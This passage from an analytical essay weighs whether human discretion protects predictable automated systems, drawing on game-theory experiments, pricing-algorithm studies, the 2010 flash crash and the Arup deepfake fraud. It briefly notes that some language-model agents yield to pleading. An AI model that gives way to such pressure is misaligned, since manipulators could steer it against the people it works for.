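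The machines' own play was also predictable. Shannon's machine beat Hagelbarger's by about 55 to 45 over several thousand games. Breazu and colleagues got a similar result with software copies, then beat both copies with a program that looked for longer patterns. An adaptive program that beats people can therefore itself be easy to beat. But a program that picked every move at random, with equal odds, would have broken even, on average, against all of these players.

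Tian and colleagues built a newer program that tries to work out how many steps ahead a person is thinking. In their version of the game, the person wins by matching the program's move. Someone who expects the program to repeat its last move will copy that move. Someone thinking one step further expects the program to predict that they will repeat their own last move, so they play the opposite. The program estimates how wins and losses shift a person between these levels of reasoning. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

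A much larger sample of human choices comes from physics. Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging local realism with human choices*, needed unpredictable settings for quantum experiments, so they recruited about 100,000 people to type zeros and ones in an online game that rewarded them for fooling a prediction program. Players made 97 million choices and typed zero 52.4% of the time, close to even. But they switched digits 64% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In matching pennies, an opponent who always bet on a switch would win an average of 0.28 a round from such a player, and by the formula used for the coin player would need only about 49 rounds to establish the habit. These figures are averages, so some people must have been harder to predict.

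People seem to randomize better when they have an opponent. *Generation of Random Series in Two-Person Strictly Competitive Games* (Rapoport and Budescu, 1992) found that people playing matching pennies against each other produced sequences closer to random than people told to imitate coin tosses, but competition did not eliminate the usual biases.

### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Gauriot, Page and Wooders note in a study of tennis that students in laboratories tend to choose each move with the wrong frequency and to let their last choice affect the next. Professional athletes have years of practice and much stronger reasons to avoid these errors.

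*Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) examined serves in ten matches between top male players. A server can aim to the receiver's left or right. If he mixes the two correctly, both win points equally often, since otherwise he could gain by using the better one more. Walker and Wooders divided the serves into 40 groups by match, server and side of the court. The two directions had significantly different success rates in only one group, when chance alone would produce about two. But the servers changed direction slightly more often than they would have if they had chosen at random. Later research with far more serves also found that players' choices depend on their previous ones, even among players ranked first in the world.

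Penalty kicks in football match the theory even more closely. In *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 of them. The table gives the percentage that scored, excluding kicks and dives to the middle.

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick goes left | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kick goes right | 92.9% | 69.9% |

If the kicker aims left with probability $k$, the goalkeeper can do no better with one dive than the other when

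$$58.3k + 92.9(1-k) = 95.0k + 69.9(1-k), \quad \text{which gives } k = 0.385.$$

Kickers aimed left 40.0% of the time. A goalkeeper who knew this and always dived left would cut the scoring rate only from 79.6% to 79.1%. Goalkeepers dived left 42.3% of the time, even closer to their theoretical rate of 42.0%. Palacios-Huerta also found no sign that players' choices depended on their earlier ones. Penalties are often weeks apart, so a kicker may feel less urge to vary his choice than a tennis server who last served a minute ago.

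This shows that people can learn to randomise well, but a loan officer or a guard rarely repeats one simple choice for years with an immediate result each time. It is also unclear whether the skill carries over to other tasks. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) found that Spanish footballers also mixed well in a laboratory card game. Levitt, List and Reiley (2010), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, found little transfer among professional poker, bridge and football players. An organisation can get randomness from software without relying on rare human talent, so premise 4 is false if discretion is meant to supply randomness.

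### Refusing to be extorted

People's willingness to turn down a profitable but unfair arrangement is more promising. Its value is clearest in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, showed that one player can fix the relationship between the two long-run average scores. An extortioner might choose a rule that guarantees

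$$s_X - 1 = 3(s_Y - 1),$$

where $s_X$ is its own average and $s_Y$ its opponent's. Whatever the opponent gains above the 1 available from mutual defection, the extortioner gains three times as much.

One rule that does this cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperate, 1/2 after only the extortioner cooperates, 7/26 after only the opponent cooperates, and 0 after both defect. It affects an opponent who cooperates at a fixed rate as follows.

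| Opponent's cooperation rate | Opponent's average score | Extortioner's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

An opponent that adjusts its behaviour to earn more will keep raising its cooperation rate, because each increase improves its earnings. It ends up with 1.91 a round, while the extortioner gets more than it could from mutual cooperation. The extortioner only has to predict that its opponent will do what earns it more, not what each move will be. Algorithmic coercion requires the same behaviour of the slow seller.

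Press and Dyson point out that an opponent who understands the rule can refuse to cooperate. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski tested this by having people play against extortionate and generous programs (*Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2014). The extortionate programs outscored every human opponent, yet earned less than the generous ones. People facing extortion cooperated less, which lowered their own earnings and the program's even more.

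Full refusal lowers the payoff of the opponent in the table by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. Suppose the extortioner's owner responds to ten rounds of refusal by switching to a rule under which both players always cooperate. The opponent has given up 9.1 but now earns 3 a round instead of 1.91, so it makes up the loss within nine rounds. If nobody is watching and the extortionate program never changes, the opponent gives up 0.91 a round for as long as the game lasts. Refusal therefore protects an actor when the other side can notice it, can change its rule and expects to deal with the actor again.

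People also give in to extortion eventually. In *Extortion Can Outperform Generosity in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2016), Zhijian Wang and colleagues used longer games and told people that their opponent was a computer. Extortion then earned more than generosity, perhaps because people saw little point in punishing a computer to change its behavior.

A person who might reject a low offer out of resentment can get a better offer than a program with a known minimum. Suppose a rival proposes how to split 10 in whole units, and a program accepts any offer of at least 3. A rival who knows this offers 3. Now suppose a person's minimum is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, which also averages 3. An offer of 3 has a 60% chance of acceptance and earns the rival $0.6 \times 7 = 4.2$ on average. An offer of 5 is always accepted and earns the rival 5, more than any other offer earns on average,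 so the rival offers 5. The person benefits from seeming unpredictable, but a program that drew its minimum at random from the same five numbers would get the same offer.

### Pricing programs and spiteful people

A rival's willingness to lose money can hurt an automated actor too. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 people act as sellers. In each market, two sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated buyers bought from the cheaper one if its price was 4 or less. Everyone played five games, each lasting many rounds against a new rival.

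One group set their own prices. A second could let a pricing program set prices for a whole game but could not intervene during it. A third could take the program's advice and override it in any round. The program started at 4 and stayed there as long as both sellers charged 4. If either seller charged a different price, the program switched to 1 and returned to 4 only after both sellers had charged 1 in the same round.

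A rival gains nothing overall by undercutting this program. A person who charges 3 takes every buyer and earns 180, while the program's user earns nothing. If the person then charges 1 alongside the program, each seller earns 30 and the program goes back to 4. Repeating the cycle earns the person an average of 105 a round, less than the 120 from always charging 4, but it leaves the program's user with an average of only 15.

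People did this anyway in 44 of the 127 markets where one seller had handed over to the program. The program's users earned 21.1 a round in those markets, compared with 90.4 where their rivals didn't use the cycle. The undercutters had practised against the program and had been shown that cooperation paid, so Normann and colleagues think they wanted to outdo the other seller. Premise 2 concerns rivals who profit from prediction, but a predictable actor may also need to worry about rivals who will give up earnings to hurt it.

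The power to override gave users little protection. The table shows average earnings per seller and round.

| | Both use the program | One uses it: user | One uses it: rival | Neither uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 120 | 57 | 95 | 50 |
| Override allowed | 69 | 61 | 61 | 70 |

People chose the program 82% of the time when they could override it and 53% when they couldn't. But when both sellers used it, each earned 51 less per round if they could override it. When the program recommended a price of 4, people often charged less. When it recommended 1, they charged more between 32% and 43% of the time, perhaps to restore high prices sooner, but this stopped the program from returning to 4. Against a rival without the program, users earned 61 if they could override it and 57 if they couldn't. This small gap means little because different people chose the program in the two groups.

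Customers were better off when a program was available to sellers. In the last game, the average price was 3.1 without a program, 2.7 when sellers could hand over to it completely, and 2.2 when they could override it.

### When an override improves the decision

Outside games like this one, an override is most useful when the person has information the program lacks. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse a simple kind of override, in which a manager limits the program's decisions. For example, if a program recommends $5.10 for a gallon of petrol but a nearby station charges $4.80, the manager might cap the price at $5.00. They show that such a limit usually adds nothing if the program's decisions approach the best possible ones as it gets more data.

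Human discretion can help if the program ignores competitors, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from corrupted data. Chen and colleagues consider reporting and measurement errors, but false data planted by a rival could do similar damage. Their cap works because it doesn't depend on the data, so a rival can't change it by corrupting the data. The cap is also a rule that the manager could write into the software once and leave there.

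Field studies suggest that people recognise some of the cases that call for an exception. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) in which merchants could change the decisions of a central planning system. Their changes reduced profits overall but raised them for growing products with little sales history. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied a child-maltreatment hotline where a technical fault sometimes gave the risk-scoring software wrong inputs. Staff were more likely to override a score when it was wrong. Nobody was trying to deceive the software, so this is only indirect evidence that staff would notice a deliberate trick.

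People also override algorithms when they shouldn't. Normann and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts made them more willing to use it but made the forecasts less accurate.

Whether overrides are worth having depends on how often rivals attack. Suppose a reviewer stops half of all attacks, each of which would cost $1,000, but also wrongly changes 2% of ordinary decisions at a cost of $50 each. If a share $x$ of decisions are attacks, the overrides pay for themselves when

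$$0.5 \times 1{,}000x > 0.02 \times 50(1-x), \quad \text{that is, when } x > \tfrac{1}{501}.$$

The reviewer is well worth having if there is one attack in every 100 decisions, but if there is only one in every 10,000, the reviewer's mistakes do about 20 times as much harm as the reviewer prevents.

### Cancelling trades after the 2010 crash

People can sometimes undo a program's decisions that they were too slow to stop. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes the best-known case. The most important halt that afternoon was automatic. At 2:45:28 pm, as stock-index futures were plunging, an exchange's software paused trading in them for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

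Many firms' trading programs had also paused so that people could decide whether to continue. Some firms chose to stay out, which was prudent for each of them but left so few buyers and sellers that some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel every trade made at least 60% away from the security's 2:40 pm price. They canceled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Nobody trading that afternoon could have known the 60% limit, because officials hadn't chosen it yet. A trader who had pushed a share down to a penny and bought it would have lost the gain, and could not have predicted the cancellation by studying the market's software.

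The same uncertainty hurt honest traders. A firm that bought a collapsing share and sold a related one to limit its risk might find that officials had cancelled only one of the two trades. Fear of this gives firms a reason to stay out of the market when buyers are most needed. In September 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved fixed limits for cancelling trades in such events, for example 30% when more than 20 securities are involved. The authorities gave up most of their advantage of surprise because traders needed to know which trades would stand.

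### Judgement as a target

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay make a different argument for keeping people involved in war. They distinguish prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgement, which determines what an organisation values and what it should do with a prediction. Machine learning makes prediction easier, but predictions are only useful with good data and clear goals. These therefore become more valuable, and in war they are often lacking. An image-recognition program may correctly identify a vehicle, for example, but someone still has to decide whether destroying it is worth the risk of widening the conflict.

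Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that a program needs human judgement because someone has to decide what it is for. This would be true even if an enemy could foresee every decision people made. They also warn that opponents will attack whatever automated forces depend on, including the judgement of the people who direct them.

Criminals already do this in commerce. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message asking for a secret payment and suspected fraud. A video call then reassured him, because the other people on it, all of them fakes, looked and sounded like his colleagues. He sent the criminals about $25 million in 15 transfers. Premise 4 relies on human responses like his suspicion, and the criminals had prepared a way to overcome it.

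Threats and bribes also work only on people who have something to give. Shops fit time-delay safes so that a robber gains nothing by threatening the cashier. Similarly, Schelling's negotiator can't be pressured into concessions she has no authority to make. A program that doesn't respond to pleading is harder to bribe or frighten than its operator, although some of the language-model agents described earlier do respond to it. Requiring two people to approve a large payment makes bribery harder but also slows legitimate payments.

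### Too slow or too agreeable

People cannot review individual trades that last milliseconds, and even when they have time, they may use it badly. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital began sending millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against it. Before trading began, staff had received 97 automated emails pointing to a problem, but nobody had acted on them. While the orders were going out, staff made the losses worse by removing new code from the servers that were working properly. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would not have required staff to diagnose the fault.

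At slower speeds, the usual weakness of human review is that reviewers agree with the program. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had used a program to help them reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. If it is right, anyone who could predict the program's output could also predict the doctors' decisions.

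A reviewer who nearly always approves also does little to deter an attacker. Suppose the attacker gains $g$ if the reviewer lets an attack through and loses $c$ if the reviewer stops it. With a probability $r$ of being stopped, attacking pays when

$$(1-r)g > rc.$$

If a reviewer stops 2% of attacks and success is worth $10,000, the attacker is deterred only if failure costs more than $490,000. The threat of prison might be enough, but the loss of an anonymous account is not. Software that stopped a random 2% of cases would deter attackers just as well, without the risk of fatigue.

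### Deciding each case or changing the rule

Most of the successes in this section and earlier ones came when people changed a policy or acted outside it, rather than when they reviewed every decision. Timber Hill changed its pricing rule, the Oslo exchange halted trading in a share, and US officials cancelled trades after the crash. In each case, people did something the program's rules didn't provide for, and premise 4 has the most support in such cases.

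Changing the rule also takes far less labour. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs two minutes to review one. Reviewing them all would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour days. One person could review a random sample of 50 in under two hours. If a rival is gaming 1% of the decisions, the chance that a day's sample includes at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 39\%,$$

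and over five days it rises to 92%. The person must still recognise the trick, but can look at each case without a customer waiting and can compare it with the others. Someone who sees 30 small purchases in a row push up a price has a better chance of understanding what is happening than someone asked to approve the thirtieth.

An attacker can try to deceive the people who revise the rule, but has fewer chances and usually has to deceive several people at once. Those people can also explain a new rule to customers more easily than a string of exceptions. But once the new rule takes effect, the program is as predictable as before, and a patient rival can start learning it again. The rival also learns about the owner. If the owner investigates only losses above a certain size, a rival who has worked out that size can keep its takings just below it.

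Periodic revision does not protect against a rival who needs only one success, as the owners of the sandwich bots found. The useful human decision against such attacks is to cap in advance how much the program can lose.
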